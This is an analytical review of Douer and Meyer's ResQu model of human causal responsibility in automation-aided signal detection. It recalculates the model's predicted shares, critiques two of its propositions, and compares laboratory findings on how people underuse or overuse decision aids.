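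This reading makes the 77 percent less strange. If the expert inspector and the expert aid work separately, they agree on about 78 items in 100. If the factory dismissed her and connected the light directly to the reject chute, its decisions on those items would be the same. A designer who wants to know what a person adds to a machine can reasonably leave out what the machine could have done without her.

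The measure makes less sense for dividing responsibility between the inspector and the aid, which Douer and Meyer also want it to do. The 23 percent left after subtracting the inspector's 77 percent is overlap between two detectors looking at the same world, and it belongs to neither alone. It can't be the aid's share, because the aid had no influence on her. By the same method, the aid's unique contribution would be the uncertainty about her click that remains for someone who knows the length she saw and her cutoff, which is zero.

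They explain why they take an average by comparing their measure with an earlier measure of causal responsibility by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. In that model, an agent's action is pivotal if a different action would have changed the outcome. The agent's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the action pivotal. For example, if a committee of five votes unanimously, two members would have to switch sides to make another member's vote pivotal, so each member's responsibility is one third.

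Douer and Meyer object that this model is deterministic and covers only one known set of past actions. A designer has to plan for future events, in which both the person and the machine sometimes err, and therefore needs the expected contribution over many events. The objection is a good one in the inspector's case, because her click decides what happens to every item. If one treats the click as her action, it is always pivotal, and she would count as fully responsible each time, even if she always did what the light indicated.

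Her 12 percent is an average over thousands of items on which she went along with the light and a small number on which she overruled it, so it doesn't mean that she is 12 percent responsible for a particular defective item. Douer and Meyer developed separate measures for single events, and these can give very different values. One of them is 0.5 whenever the person's own information and the machine's imply the same probabilities.

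### Changing behavior and short records

Entropy is calculated from probabilities, but an analyst usually has only a record of what happened. To estimate the probabilities from that record, Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system is stationary and ergodic. *Stationary* means that the probabilities don't change over time. *Ergodic* means that the true probabilities can be estimated from a long enough record of one run of the system. A system can look steady without being ergodic. For example, if luck on the first morning determined whether an inspector copied the lights or ignored them for the rest of her career, the probabilities for both kinds of inspector couldn't be estimated from a record of just one.

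Learning and fatigue violate the first condition, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose the less accurate inspector ignores the better light for the first half of a session, then realizes how good it is and copies it for the second half. Her share is 94 percent in the first half and zero in the second, for an average of 47 percent. Pooling the data from the whole session would give about 68 percent. She appears to follow the light erratically in the pooled data, so the formula counts her change in strategy as unpredictability in her clicks.

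Douer and Meyer recommend limiting the calculation to periods when behavior is stable. In the laboratory, each participant made 100 decisions with each aid, and the first 50 were for learning. When behavior keeps changing, they suggest calculating the share repeatedly and checking whether it stabilizes.

Entropy estimated from a short record, such as a block of 50 decisions, tends to be too low. The ideal inspector overrules the better light less than once in 50 items on average. In about 46 percent of such blocks she would not overrule it at all, and her measured share would be zero. Direct calculation from the worked case gives an average estimate of about 9 percent, compared with a true value of 12 percent. For people with larger shares, the estimate is around two percentage points too low. Averaging over many participants reduces random variation but does not remove this bias. Douer and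 Meyer mention no correction for it, though it is small and would make people look slightly less responsible than they were.

Outside the laboratory, the analyst may have no usable record of a person's decisions and have to work from known properties of the system. Douer and Meyer suggest varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the answer changes. This can work well, as in the dairy control room that Douer and colleagues studied, where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The researchers calculated from factory records that the alert is right 99.975 percent of the time, but they had only the operators' own estimate, 90 percent, of how accurately operators can tell whether a tank is empty.

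That estimate could be badly wrong without affecting the result. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and an unnecessary check costs about 750. An operator would therefore have to judge tanks correctly about 99.8 percent of the time before doubting an alert would save money. Anyone less accurate should follow every alert, which makes H(X|Y), and therefore the theoretical share, zero.

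## How the predicted share changes with ability and preferences

In the article that introduced the ResQu model, Douer and Meyer calculated the theoretical share for users and aids with a wide range of abilities and stated two general propositions about how it changes.

Their example is a weapon system. It detects entities around it and classifies each one as a target or as noise, which here means something that looks like a target but shouldn't be attacked. A human operator, who has some information of their own, then decides whether to engage. One entity in five is a target. The payoff ratio is 2/3, the same as the inspector's, so the best criterion for either detector working alone is

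β* = (0.8 / 0.2) × (2/3) ≈ 2.7

The operator and the weapon both use this criterion, which makes a weak detector rarely flag anything. A detector working alone would flag about 9 percent of the targets at d' = 0.6 and 88 percent at d' = 3.

### Ability and the share

Douer and Meyer varied both sensitivities from 0.6 to 3 and graphed the results. The shares in this table are new calculations from their formulas.

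| User d'H | Aid d'A = 0.6 | Aid d'A = 1 | Aid d'A = 2 | Aid d'A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 33% | 3% | under 1% |
| 1 | 93% | 71% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 98% | 89% | 55% | 23% |
| 3 | 98% | 92% | 64% | 34% |

The share falls along every row as the aid improves and rises down every column as the user improves (the two figures of 98 percent are 98.0 and 98.5 before rounding). For a user with a d' of 1, the share drops from nearly 100 percent with the weakest aid to almost zero with the best one, although the user has the same authority over the decision in both cases.

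Douer and Meyer summarize the pattern with the ratio of the aid's sensitivity to the user's, R = d'A/d'H. When the aid is more than twice as sensitive as the user, the user's predicted share of responsibility drops below 20 percent, and beyond three times it is very close to zero. When the aid is less than a third as sensitive as the user, the user is almost fully responsible.

These are good but inexact rules of thumb. At a ratio of 2, the recalculated share is 22 percent for sensitivities of 0.6 and 1.2, 19.5 percent for 1 and 2, and 12 percent for 1.5 and 3. At a ratio of 3 it is between 2 and 5 percent, and at one third it is between 92 and 98 percent. An analyst who knows only that an aid is "at least three times as good" as its user can therefore say that the user's theoretical share is small. Douer and Meyer consider this a practical advantage because it's often easier to compare two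 detectors than to measure either one.

In these calculations the share gets very small but never reaches zero. The user's readings follow a bell curve, so occasionally one is extreme enough to outweigh even an excellent aid. The dairy operators have no such readings, only a memory of when they last filled a tank. Douer and colleagues calculated that even an operator who thinks the tank still contains milk should follow the alert, so the share there is exactly zero.

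### Equally good detectors

The ratio is least informative when the user and the aid are equally good. One might expect each to get half of the responsibility, but the share depends on how good they both are. Douer and Meyer give a range of 60–80 percent when both sensitivities are low and 40–60 percent when both are high. Recalculating along the diagonal gives the following:

| Both d' | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
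|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's share | 74% | 71% | 64% | 55% | 44% | 34% |

The upper range is right, but the lower one stops too early. The share falls below 40 percent at a d' of about 2.7 and is 34 percent at 3, which is still within the range they studied.

Douer and Meyer explain the difference by how much the user relies on the aid. They argue that a weak aid can't add much to the decision, so users depend on their own ability even if it is limited. When the user and the aid are both accurate, the user gives similar weight to each.

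The cutoffs don't fit this explanation well. When both detectors have a d' of 0.6, the optimal gap between the user's cutoffs is 2.2 standard deviations. The gap is 1.8 when both have a d' of 1, 1.7 when both have a d' of 2, and 1.8 when both have a d' of 3. Relative to their own reading, ideal users give a weak partner at least as much weight as a strong one.

How often the user and the aid would agree anyway changes more, and the ResQu measure subtracts this agreement from the user's share. When both sensitivities rise from 1 to 3, the ResQu share drops from 71 to 34 percent. The adjusted ratio H(X|Y,T)/H(X|T), which compares clicks and lights separately for signals and noise, drops only from 75 to 72 percent. A low ResQu share for an expert with an expert aid is therefore weak evidence that the expert was following the aid.

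### Proposition 1

Proposition 1 states that the share always falls as d'A rises and always rises with d'H. Douer and Meyer's proof has one lemma for each half. In both lemmas, they describe what the user's behavior tends toward and then assume that the share moves steadily in that direction.

The lemma about the user holds the aid fixed, which also fixes the two criteria, β_red and β_green. The cutoffs are ln β / d'H, so they move closer together as the user's sensitivity, d'H, increases. The user's action then depends less on the aid's output. Douer and Meyer conclude that the mutual information between the action and the output falls steadily, the remaining uncertainty H(X|Y) rises steadily, and the ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) must also rise.

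The problem is in the last steps. A more sensitive user has cutoffs that are closer together, but also makes fewer mistakes, which can make the clicks easier to predict.

Suppose that only one item in 100 is defective and that an error on a defective item costs 99 times as much as one on an intact item. The rarity of defects and the high cost of missing them cancel out, so the best criterion for working alone is still 1. The inspector has the better light, with d'A = 2.3 and β = 1. All of the model's assumptions hold, and direct calculation gives these shares:

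| Inspector's d'H | 1 | 2.3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 18% | 70% | 78% | 81% | 78% | 74% |

The share peaks at around d'H = 4 and then falls. The remaining uncertainty starts to fall earlier, from 0.27 bits at a sensitivity of 2.3 to 0.08 bits at 5. This contradicts the lemma, which requires the uncertainty to rise over that range.

The inspector's false alarms explain the peak. With a d' of 3, she rejects about 48 items in 1,000, and about 38 of them are intact. Many of these are items with a green light that looked too long to her, so the light poorly predicts which items she will reject. As she gets closer to perfect, the false alarms disappear. Almost everything she rejects is then defective, and the light flags most of those items too.

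The lemma about the aid has a smaller flaw. Douer and Meyer state that the aid's hit rate and true-negative rate both rise steadily toward 1 as d'A increases. With a fixed criterion, the true-negative rate is

Φ(d'A/2 + ln β / d'A)

and for β above 1 this falls until d'A = √(2 ln β) before it rises. With their criterion of 2.7, the turning point is at about 1.4. The true-negative rate is about 97 percent at d'A = 0.6, 92 percent at 1.4 and 97 percent again at 3. This happens because a very weak detector with a strict criterion almost never answers "signal", so it rarely gives a false alarm.

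Even if both rates did rise steadily, the proof would be incomplete. Douer and Meyer show that the share falls to zero for a perfect aid, but it could still rise somewhere before that point. H(X) changes along with H(X|Y), so the proof has to track their ratio. This half of the proposition may well be true, since the share doesn't rise as the aid improves in any of the recalculated cases.

In practice, the ordering in Proposition 1 is reliable over the range that Douer and Meyer examined. Every comparison in the first table is consistent with it, as are the shares for the inspector's four combinations with 40 percent defects (69, 12, 87 and 47 percent). Even when defects are very rare, the reversal appears only for users well above that range.

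### Proposition 2

According to Proposition 2, if the user and the aid have the same payoffs, the share tends to 0 as the ratio R becomes very large and to 100 percent as R approaches 0.

The claim about large ratios holds up. R can grow because the aid becomes nearly perfect, in which case a sensible user copies it. R can also grow because the user becomes nearly unable to tell signals from noise, which moves the user's cutoffs so far apart that no ordinary reading would lead the user to overrule the aid. In both cases the aid's output determines the action, so the share goes to zero.

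R can also approach 0 in two ways, with different results. If the aid gets worse until its d' is zero, its output is unrelated to the items and the user's share rises to 100 percent. If the user gets better while the aid stays the same, the aid's output still carries information about the items, and therefore about what the user will do, so the user's share stays below 100 percent.

A perfect inspector shows how large the difference is. She rejects every defective item and accepts every intact one, so her click is the same as the item's true state, T. Her share is then

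H(T|Y) / H(T)

which is the uncertainty about the item that remains after seeing the light, divided by the uncertainty beforehand. With 40 percent defects and the better light, H(T) is 0.971 bits. After a red light an item is defective with a probability of 82 percent, and after a green light with a probability of 9 percent, which leaves 0.531 bits on average. New arithmetic from the model's formula therefore gives

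0.531 / 0.971 ≈ 55%

The proposition puts this value at 100 percent. In this case, improving the inspector's detection ability still leaves her well short of full responsibility. Her share is 12 percent at d'H = 1, 47 percent at 2.3 and 52 percent at 3, and levels off at about 55 percent. With the weaker light (d'A = 1), her share levels off at about 89 percent, only slightly above the 87 percent she has at d'H = 2.3.

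The result can be even further from the proposition if both detectors are extremely good. If the user has a d' of 100 and the aid has a d' of 10, the user is ten times as sensitive, but the aid alone still makes fewer than one error in a million. The aid's output predicts nearly every action, so the share is practically zero. A ratio close to 0 is compatible with almost any share, depending on how good the aid is.

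Douer and Meyer's proof starts with effective sensitivity. The pair's d' has to lie between the user's own d'H and the upper limit for two detectors, which they write as

d'H ≤ d'eff ≤ √(d'H² + R²·d'H²)

They conclude that as R approaches 0, the pair does no better than the user alone, and a rational user will rely mainly on their own ability. They then infer that the user's action X "will be independent from the automation classification variable, Y". This doesn't follow, because a user can ignore the aid completely and still agree with it most of the time, since both respond to the same items.

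This is a familiar error in the study of causes. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), which proposes conditions that any measure of causal strength should satisfy, points out that a statistical dependence between two variables matches the effect of an intervention only if the dependence comes from a direct influence and no part of it comes from a common cause. The state of the item is a common cause of the light and the click. If someone swapped the lights at random, a perfect inspector would click as before, even though the original lights predicted her clicks quite well.

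The range of values Douer and Meyer use partly hides the problem. Their users never have a d' above 3, so a ratio below one third always means an aid with a d' below 1. An aid that weak can't predict much, and the user's share is above 90 percent, which fits the proposition. The safe version of the claim is that a user's share approaches 100 percent as the aid becomes useless.

Saad and Meyer (2024), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, present a later model that instead bases its measure of the aid's influence on causation strength, and they apply it to a yes-or-no decision that unfolds over time. They found that an aid needs high sensitivity to influence people much, but that even a highly sensitive aid is unlikely to sway highly sensitive users from their original position. The ResQu share doesn't show this directly, because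 it falls when the aid gets better even if the user would have made the same decision without the aid.

### Different preferences

So far we have assumed that the user and the aid have the same criterion. In practice, designers and users may disagree about how serious errors are or how common signals are. This disagreement can give a user with poor detection ability a large share of the responsibility, even with an excellent aid.

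For example, the inspector with d'H = 1 and the better light has a theoretical share of 12 percent at the neutral criterion. Douer and Meyer predict that her share would rise to 73 percent if the designers lowered the light's criterion to 0.03 without changing its sensitivity.

With 40 percent defects, a criterion of 0.03 would be right for someone who thought that missing a defect was 50 times as bad as rejecting an intact item, but her own payoffs make it only one and a half times as bad. The same criterion would also suit someone who shared her payoffs but expected about 96 percent of the items to be defective.

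The predictive values explain the jump in her share. Before she sees the light, the chance of a defect is 40 percent. The low-criterion light is red for about 79 percent of the items, but only 51 percent of those items are defective. A red light therefore raises the chance of a defect by 11 percentage points, and she still has to judge most of those items by their length. She rejects about 65 percent of the red-light items, which leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty about her click when the light is red.

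A green light is right about 99 percent of the time, and she has no good reason to overrule it. The uncertainty about her click is then practically zero. Weighting the two colors by their frequency gives

H(X|Y) ≈ 0.786 × 0.933 + 0.214 × 0 ≈ 0.733 bits

Overall she rejects 51 percent of the items, so H(X) is almost exactly 1 bit and her share is 73 percent.

The next table shows the predicted shares at intermediate criteria and when the designers move the criterion in the other direction. The shares for criteria of 0.1, 0.3 and 33 are new calculations.

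| Light's criterion β | Red lights | Defective, if red | Intact, if green | Inspector's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 79% | 51% | 99% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 60% | 98% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 71% | 96% | 24% |
| 1 | 43% | 82% | 91% | 12% |
| 33 | 14% | 98% | 70% | 76% |

A moderate disagreement doesn't matter much. Lowering the automation's criterion to about a third of hers doubles her share, but the share remains small. Below that, her share rises steeply, to 49 percent at 0.1 and 73 percent at 0.03, because a red light becomes weaker evidence.

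The light with a criterion of 33 is the mirror image of the one at 0.03. It is red only for the most obvious defects, and she can reject those items without much thought. It is green for everything else, including most of the defective items, so a green light gives her little information and she has to decide for herself.

Douer and Meyer say that users generally rely less on an aid whose preferences differ from their own. In this example, that is true only of red. With the 0.03 light, the ideal inspector gives red much less weight than she would with the neutral light, but she follows green even more strictly. Her share is large because red, the uninformative color, is also the common one.

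The inspector's share is higher with the 0.03 light because that light is less useful to her. At her best cutoffs, she earns about 420 points per 1,000 items with it, compared with 707 with the neutral light. A designer could therefore raise a user's share by choosing a worse setting for the aid, but the decisions would also get worse.

The prediction of 73 percent also depends heavily on assuming that the user knows how the designers set the aid. Suppose the inspector can tell that the light is accurate but doesn't realize how low its cutoff is, and therefore keeps the cutoffs that suit the neutral light. She would then reject 96 percent of the red items. By the same formula, her share would be about 26 percent, and she would earn only about 270 points.

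In the weapon example, Douer and Meyer looked at mismatched criteria for three ability ratios. When the weapon was three times as sensitive as its operator and their criteria were similar, the operator's share was below 10 percent. It rose to 40–50 percent when the operator's criterion was more than ten times higher or lower than the weapon's. At a ratio of 1.5, with neither detector very sensitive, a mismatch had a larger effect because the weapon wasn't accurate enough to make up for the difference in preferences.

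When the operator was three times as sensitive as the weapon, the operator's share was very high whatever the two criteria were. The same holds for a more accurate inspector (d'H = 2.3) with the weaker light (d'A = 1). Her share is 87 percent at the neutral criterion. Lowering the light's criterion to 0.03 raises her share to almost 100 percent, because a light this weak with a cutoff this low would be red for 99.9 percent of the items. She loses very little from the change, because she was already making most of the decisions herself.

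## What people did in the laboratory

So far the inspector has been an ideal user who knows the aid's error rates and always picks the best cutoffs. Douer and Meyer tested real people in two experiments, using the same factory story, payoffs and defect rate as in the examples above. The participants were ninety students at Tel Aviv University, most of them studying engineering.

### The two experiments

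On each trial, a rectangle of fixed width and varying height appeared on the screen for 30 seconds, along with a small red or green square. The student clicked Accept or Reject, and the program then showed the points won or lost and whether the answer was correct. The rectangle kept changing position so that students could not mark a cutoff by holding a finger against the screen.

The first experiment had 60 students. Douer and Meyer adjusted the overlap between long and short rectangles so that half of the students had a d'H of 1 and the other half 2.3. Every student worked with both a weaker aid (d'A = 1) and a better one (d'A = 2.3). They knew that only the last 50 of their 100 decisions with each aid would count toward their performance.

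The second experiment had 30 new students, all with a d'H of 1, and two aids, both with a d'A of 2.3. One aid had the neutral criterion and the other the very low one of 0.03.

Each student received 40 shekels, about $12. One student in each group also won 100 shekels in a draw that favored students with higher scores. The cover story was that the factory was considering buying an aid and that the students' task was to rate and compare the two candidates.

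No student did the task without an aid, so the values of d'H describe how distinguishable the rectangles were and may overstate how well the students could judge them. A student who misread heights or forgot her cutoff would have had a lower sensitivity than these values indicate.

### Predicted and measured shares

| Experiment | User d'H | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
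| 1 | 1 | d'A = 1, β = 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | d'A = 2.3, β = 1 | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 | d'A = 1, β = 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 2.3 | d'A = 2.3, β = 1 | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | d'A = 2.3, β = 1 | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | 1 | d'A = 2.3, β = 0.03 | 73% | 85% |

As the model predicts, the students' share of the decision was smaller when the aid was better and larger when the students themselves were better. Both effects were statistically significant. Changing the aid's criterion from 1 to 0.03 roughly doubled the students' share, even though the aid's sensitivity stayed the same.

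Most of the changes were smaller than they should have been. In the first experiment, the better aid should have lowered the share by 57 points for the less accurate students and 40 for the more accurate ones, but it lowered the share by 31 and 25. Being more accurate should have raised the share by 18 points with the weaker aid and 35 with the better one, but it raised the share by 8 and 14.

The experiment's design may explain why the students responded more to the aid's ability than to their own. Every student tried both aids and was told to compare them, but experienced only one level of difficulty, so had no other level to compare it with.

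The model's main error is for less accurate students using the better neutral aid. It predicts a 12 percent share of the decision for them, but their measured share was 46 percent. In the second experiment, different students in the same condition had a 43 percent share, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Short records don't explain the gap, since they make measured shares slightly too low.

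### A gap half as wide as it should be

Douer and Meyer looked for the cause in the students' cutoffs and effective sensitivity.

| User d'H | Aid | Best gap | Observed gap | Best effective d' | Observed effective d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d'A = 1, β = 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | d'A = 2.3, β = 1 (both experiments) | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | d'A = 1, β = 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
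| 2.3 | d'A = 2.3, β = 1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | d'A = 2.3, β = 0.03 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the students working with the aid had an effective sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3. They would have done better if they had always followed the aid's lights.

The second experiment gives the students' cutoffs separately for each color. With the neutral aid, the cutoffs were −1 after red and +1 after green, when they should have been −1.95 and +1.95, so the students complied too little and relied too little, by the same amount. A new calculation from these cutoffs shows that, out of 1,000 items, such a student overrules the light about 97 times and is right in only about 39 of those cases. The ideal user overrules it about 16 times.

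This narrow gap is enough to explain the excess share. Centering each observed gap in the first experiment on zero and recalculating the share gives 79, 46, 87 and 56 percent, in the order of the first table. The measured shares were 77, 46, 85 and 60 percent.

The results for the low-criterion aid are harder to interpret. After a red light, the students' cutoff was −0.1, close to the best value of −0.4. After a green light, it was 0.6, far below the best value of 4.6, which Douer and Meyer read as a serious lack of reliance on the aid. Because four in five lights were red, the students still behaved nearly correctly most of the time. Their share of responsibility was therefore fairly close to the prediction, even though the gap between their two cutoffs was much too small.

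However, a block of 50 trials is too short to measure a cutoff of 4.6. It contains about 11 green lights, and fewer than one block in ten would contain even one defective item under a green light, so most blocks can't be used to estimate how often a student catches defects under green. A common correction, which adds half a case to every count, would make a student who accepted every green item appear to have a cutoff of about 0.9. The measured share of 85 percent also suggests that the cutoff after green was not really 0.6, because the share should then have been about 91 percent. A share of 85 percent fits a student who rejected about one green item in 20, which is still too many but far fewer than a cutoff of 0.6 would imply.

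The observed effective sensitivity with this aid was 1.0, no higher than the rectangles alone allowed, so a share near the predicted value didn't mean that the students used the aid well.

Something besides the weight students gave the aid also lowered their performance. With the weaker aid, the more accurate students left exactly the right average gap but reached only 2.1, when they should have reached 2.3 by ignoring the aid. Misread heights and inconsistent cutoffs would explain this, as would differences between students that cancel out in the average, with some following the aid too much and others too little. The same losses presumably occurred in the other conditions, so distrust doesn't account for all of the shortfall there.

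### The correlation of 0.98

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured shares and conclude that the model describes how people behave, as well as how they ought to. The correlation is correct, but it comes from six condition means, two of which are the same condition run twice. (The printed significance level, p < .0001, is too small for six points and should be about .0004.)

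A correlation shows how close points lie to a straight line, and the line doesn't have to be the one on which prediction equals result. Fitting a line to the six means gives approximately

measured share = 37 + 0.58 × predicted share

with both shares in percentage points. A model that predicted the level correctly would have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. On the fitted line, a user who should contribute nothing still keeps 37 percent of the decision.

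The model's predictions miss the measured shares by 17 percentage points on average. Guessing 66 percent for all six conditions would have missed by 16. That guess uses the average of the results, which nobody knew beforehand, but the comparison shows that the 0.98 is a poor measure of accuracy. The model is good at predicting which of two arrangements will leave people with a larger share of the decision, but poor at predicting how large that share will be.

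Part of the flattening occurs because a share can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. A user whose best share is 12 percent has little room to go lower, so nearly all her misjudgments and slips raise it. At 87 percent, the share has less room to rise than to fall. Allowing for any realistic amount of human inconsistency would therefore raise the low predictions most.

The condition means also hide large differences between people. The preprint lists a standard deviation of 4 points beside the mean of 43 percent, but this must be the standard error, because the reported test statistic implies far more variation. With 30 students, a standard error of 4 points means that individual shares had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Some students in that condition were probably close to the ideal 12 percent, while others kept more than 60 percent.

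Douer and Meyer suggest adding people's systematic deviations to the model when using it to predict behavior. The fitted line would be a crude way to do this. With it, a designer would expect about 44 percent where the model gives 12. But the line fits six points that were also used to derive it, and only new conditions with other tasks and users could test it.

### Why the weak users held on

The authors attribute this to the less accurate students overestimating their own ability compared with the aid's. Earlier studies had found the same tendency, especially in people who perform badly.

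The cutoffs allow a rough check of whether students left too narrow a gap because they overestimated their own ability. The best gap is inversely proportional to the user's own d', so a student who thinks she is better than she is will leave too narrow a gap. If this were the only cause, a student with a d' of 1 would have to think it was about 2 to leave a gap of 2.0 with the better aid, but about 1.3 to leave a gap of 1.2 with the weaker aid. Her own ability was the same with both aids, so a fixed overestimate can't explain both gaps. She must also have underestimated the better aid. In the questionnaire the students rated the better aid above the weaker one, so they had noticed a difference, though apparently not how large it was.

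Having only 50 trials to learn how accurate each color was explains only a small part of the gap, if the students learned correctly from the feedback. A student who began by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely, and updated correctly, would have best cutoffs of about −1.8 and +1.6 after an average learning block with the better neutral aid. Those cutoffs are a little cautious, but the real students' were at −1 and +1. People may learn much more slowly than this, however.

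The incentives to learn were weak too. In a scored block of 50 trials, a student who copied the better light would earn 35 points on average, and one with an effective sensitivity of 2.0 would earn about 31. Luck alone moves the score by about six points, so a student could hardly have noticed a loss of about four points from her results. In a group of 15, the extra points would have raised her expected winnings in the draw by less than one shekel.

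*Probability matching* is another possible explanation. In many guessing games, people choose each option about as often as it turns out to be right, instead of always choosing the likelier one. A student who did this here would follow the better aid without question on 87 percent of the items, because it is right 87 percent of the time, and use her own judgment on the rest. New calculations give such a student an effective sensitivity of 2.1, close to the observed 2.0, but a share of only 27 percent, compared with the measured 43 and 46 percent.

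If she deferred to the aid on only about 73 percent of the items, the share would match. Her effective sensitivity would be 1.9, compared with 2.1 for a student who uses two cutoffs that are too close together. The observed value lies between the two, so the averages don't show whether the students weighed the light against the rectangle each time or switched between copying the light and ignoring it. As with the coin-flip rule, the students' d' under each color of the light would help to tell which they did, because it should fall to about 0.5 for a student who switches.

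The students may also have wanted to take part. Their instructions described people with a job to do, and clicking whatever the light showed doesn't feel like doing a job. They also had to rate the aids, and one way to judge an aid is to keep checking it. Wiczorek and Meyer prefer an explanation of this kind for their own results. They think people see the aid as a teammate and try to use both the aid's advice and their own judgment, whether or not this improves the decisions.

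### Evidence from other experiments

The most useful comparison is with people who already know how good the aid is. Bartlett and McCarley asked volunteers to sort patterns of blue and orange dots, described as samples of a fictional mineral, by their dominant color. The aid had a d' of 3, and the instructions gave its accuracy as 93 percent. In three experiments with about 40 people each, the aid raised their sensitivity by roughly half a unit. The best use of a yes-or-no aid would have added another 0.65 to 0.75. In each experiment, average sensitivity was lower than if people had simply followed the better of the aid and their own judgment, although in the third the difference fell just short of the study's threshold.

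The gap between people's cutoffs was again about half the best size. It was about 1.3 in each experiment, whereas the reported model errors imply best values of 2.6 to 2.8. Knowing the aid's accuracy evidently didn't correct this, and neither did the points that Bartlett and McCarley added in the third experiment. Probability matching again predicted the joint sensitivity well but the cutoffs badly.

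In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence as a number. People did no better with the number than without it, although in theory it should have helped a great deal, since a user could overrule weak advice and follow strong advice.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports the same inefficiency when people searched X-ray images of luggage for knives with the help of a 93-percent-reliable aid. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), the usual explanation for such results is a "sluggish" cutoff strategy, in which people move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough.

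If people adjust too little, they should lose the most benefit with good aids, which require the largest adjustments. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent reliable. The two better aids improved people's discrimination, but the weakest did not. The weakest aid could have helped only a little, so people who gave it little weight lost almost nothing.

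*Leaving money on the table* extends this to task difficulty. Its 127 participants fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when their own task was hardest. Douer and Meyer found their large excess under the same conditions, so it looks more like a general tendency than a result specific to their rectangle task or to Israeli engineering students.

Good feedback can reduce the problem. The 80 students in the experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer had an average d' of 1.8 when they worked alone. Half of them then worked with an aid that had a d' of 2.6. Everyone had feedback during 80 training trials, but only half continued to get it during the 200 trials that followed. The effective sensitivity of the person and the aid together was 2.0 without continued feedback and 2.5 with it.

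Compliance and reliance in this experiment add up to a gap of about 1.4 without feedback and 2.3 with it. For a student with a d' of 1.8, the best gap would be about 2.5, so people who kept getting feedback gave the aid nearly the right weight on average. This is the best evidence here that practice helps, but these students had 280 trials with one aid and were much closer to it in ability than the weak users in Douer and Meyer's experiments were to theirs. Even so, student and aid together did slightly worse than the aid alone.

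The same study casts doubt on overconfidence as the main cause. How confident students felt after working alone didn't predict how much they later followed the aid. Their trust in the aid after training did predict their reliance on it, with a correlation of 0.31. But that figure pools students who had a good aid with students who had a poor one. Those with the good aid trusted it more and relied on it more, which could produce the correlation even if trust had no effect on reliance.

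What people know about the aid's reasoning also seems to matter. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied a ship-steering game with an aid that recommended a turn and was right 87 percent of the time. In an earlier version, people had followed it on 71 percent of trials. They followed it 89 percent of the time when it recommended turning right, as the navigation rules they had learned require, and 63 percent when it recommended turning left. When the researchers changed the aid to take those rules into account and told people so, people followed it more often and the ships passed each other more safely.

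In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed the aid's confidence beside each recommendation, but this had no benefit. People followed the aid less on harder problems, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The aid made more mistakes on those problems, and people's trust in it fell.

Results from tasks other than signal detection fit the pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The tasks varied too much to test the ResQu model, but the model's case of a weak user with a strong aid is one in which the AI is better.

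McCarley (2020) reported in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people combined their judgments with an aid's much less efficiently than two people combined theirs with each other. A general desire to influence the decision would affect both kinds of pair, so it can't fully explain why people combined their judgments with the aid's so inefficiently.

### When people follow too much

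These results don't show that people always underuse aids. In ResQu terms, someone relies too much on an aid when their measured share of responsibility is below the theoretical one. Douer and Meyer had only one condition where this could easily have happened on average, in which accurate students used the weaker aid. Their measured share was 85 percent, practically the same as the predicted 87.

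Wiczorek and Meyer believe that they did find overuse. The other half of their students had an aid with a d' of only 1.05, and their joint sensitivity fell to 1.6, below the 1.8 they had reached alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that these students should have ignored the aid. But users should still give some weight to an aid weaker than themselves if its errors are independent of theirs. The best gap for these students would have been about 0.9, and their actual gaps were 0.7 without feedback and 1.1 with it. With these gaps, their joint sensitivity should have been nearly 2.0. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the loss, because the aided block was the longest and came after 200 earlier trials.

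Excluding participants can also hide overuse. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students classify shapes with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time. They excluded four of the students for getting fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the aid was wrong, which they took as a sign that these students weren't engaging with the task. But someone who always copied the aid would have gotten all of those shapes wrong. If the four were copying, the researchers removed the clearest cases of overuse from their analysis.

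The same students also worked with an aid that was right half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. They responded more slowly with it than with no aid, so worthless advice can evidently slow people down even if they don't follow it.

Professionals who seem to overuse an aid may be skilled enough to reach the same answers without it. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared certified airport screeners with students. The aid improved the students' performance but not the screeners', although the screeners agreed with it more often, both when it reported a weapon and when it didn't. The researchers counted this agreement as compliance and reliance, but the screeners may sometimes have agreed with the aid without being influenced by it, like the inspector who ignores her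 light. Measuring the aid's influence requires a baseline without the aid, such as the one Wiczorek and Meyer used.

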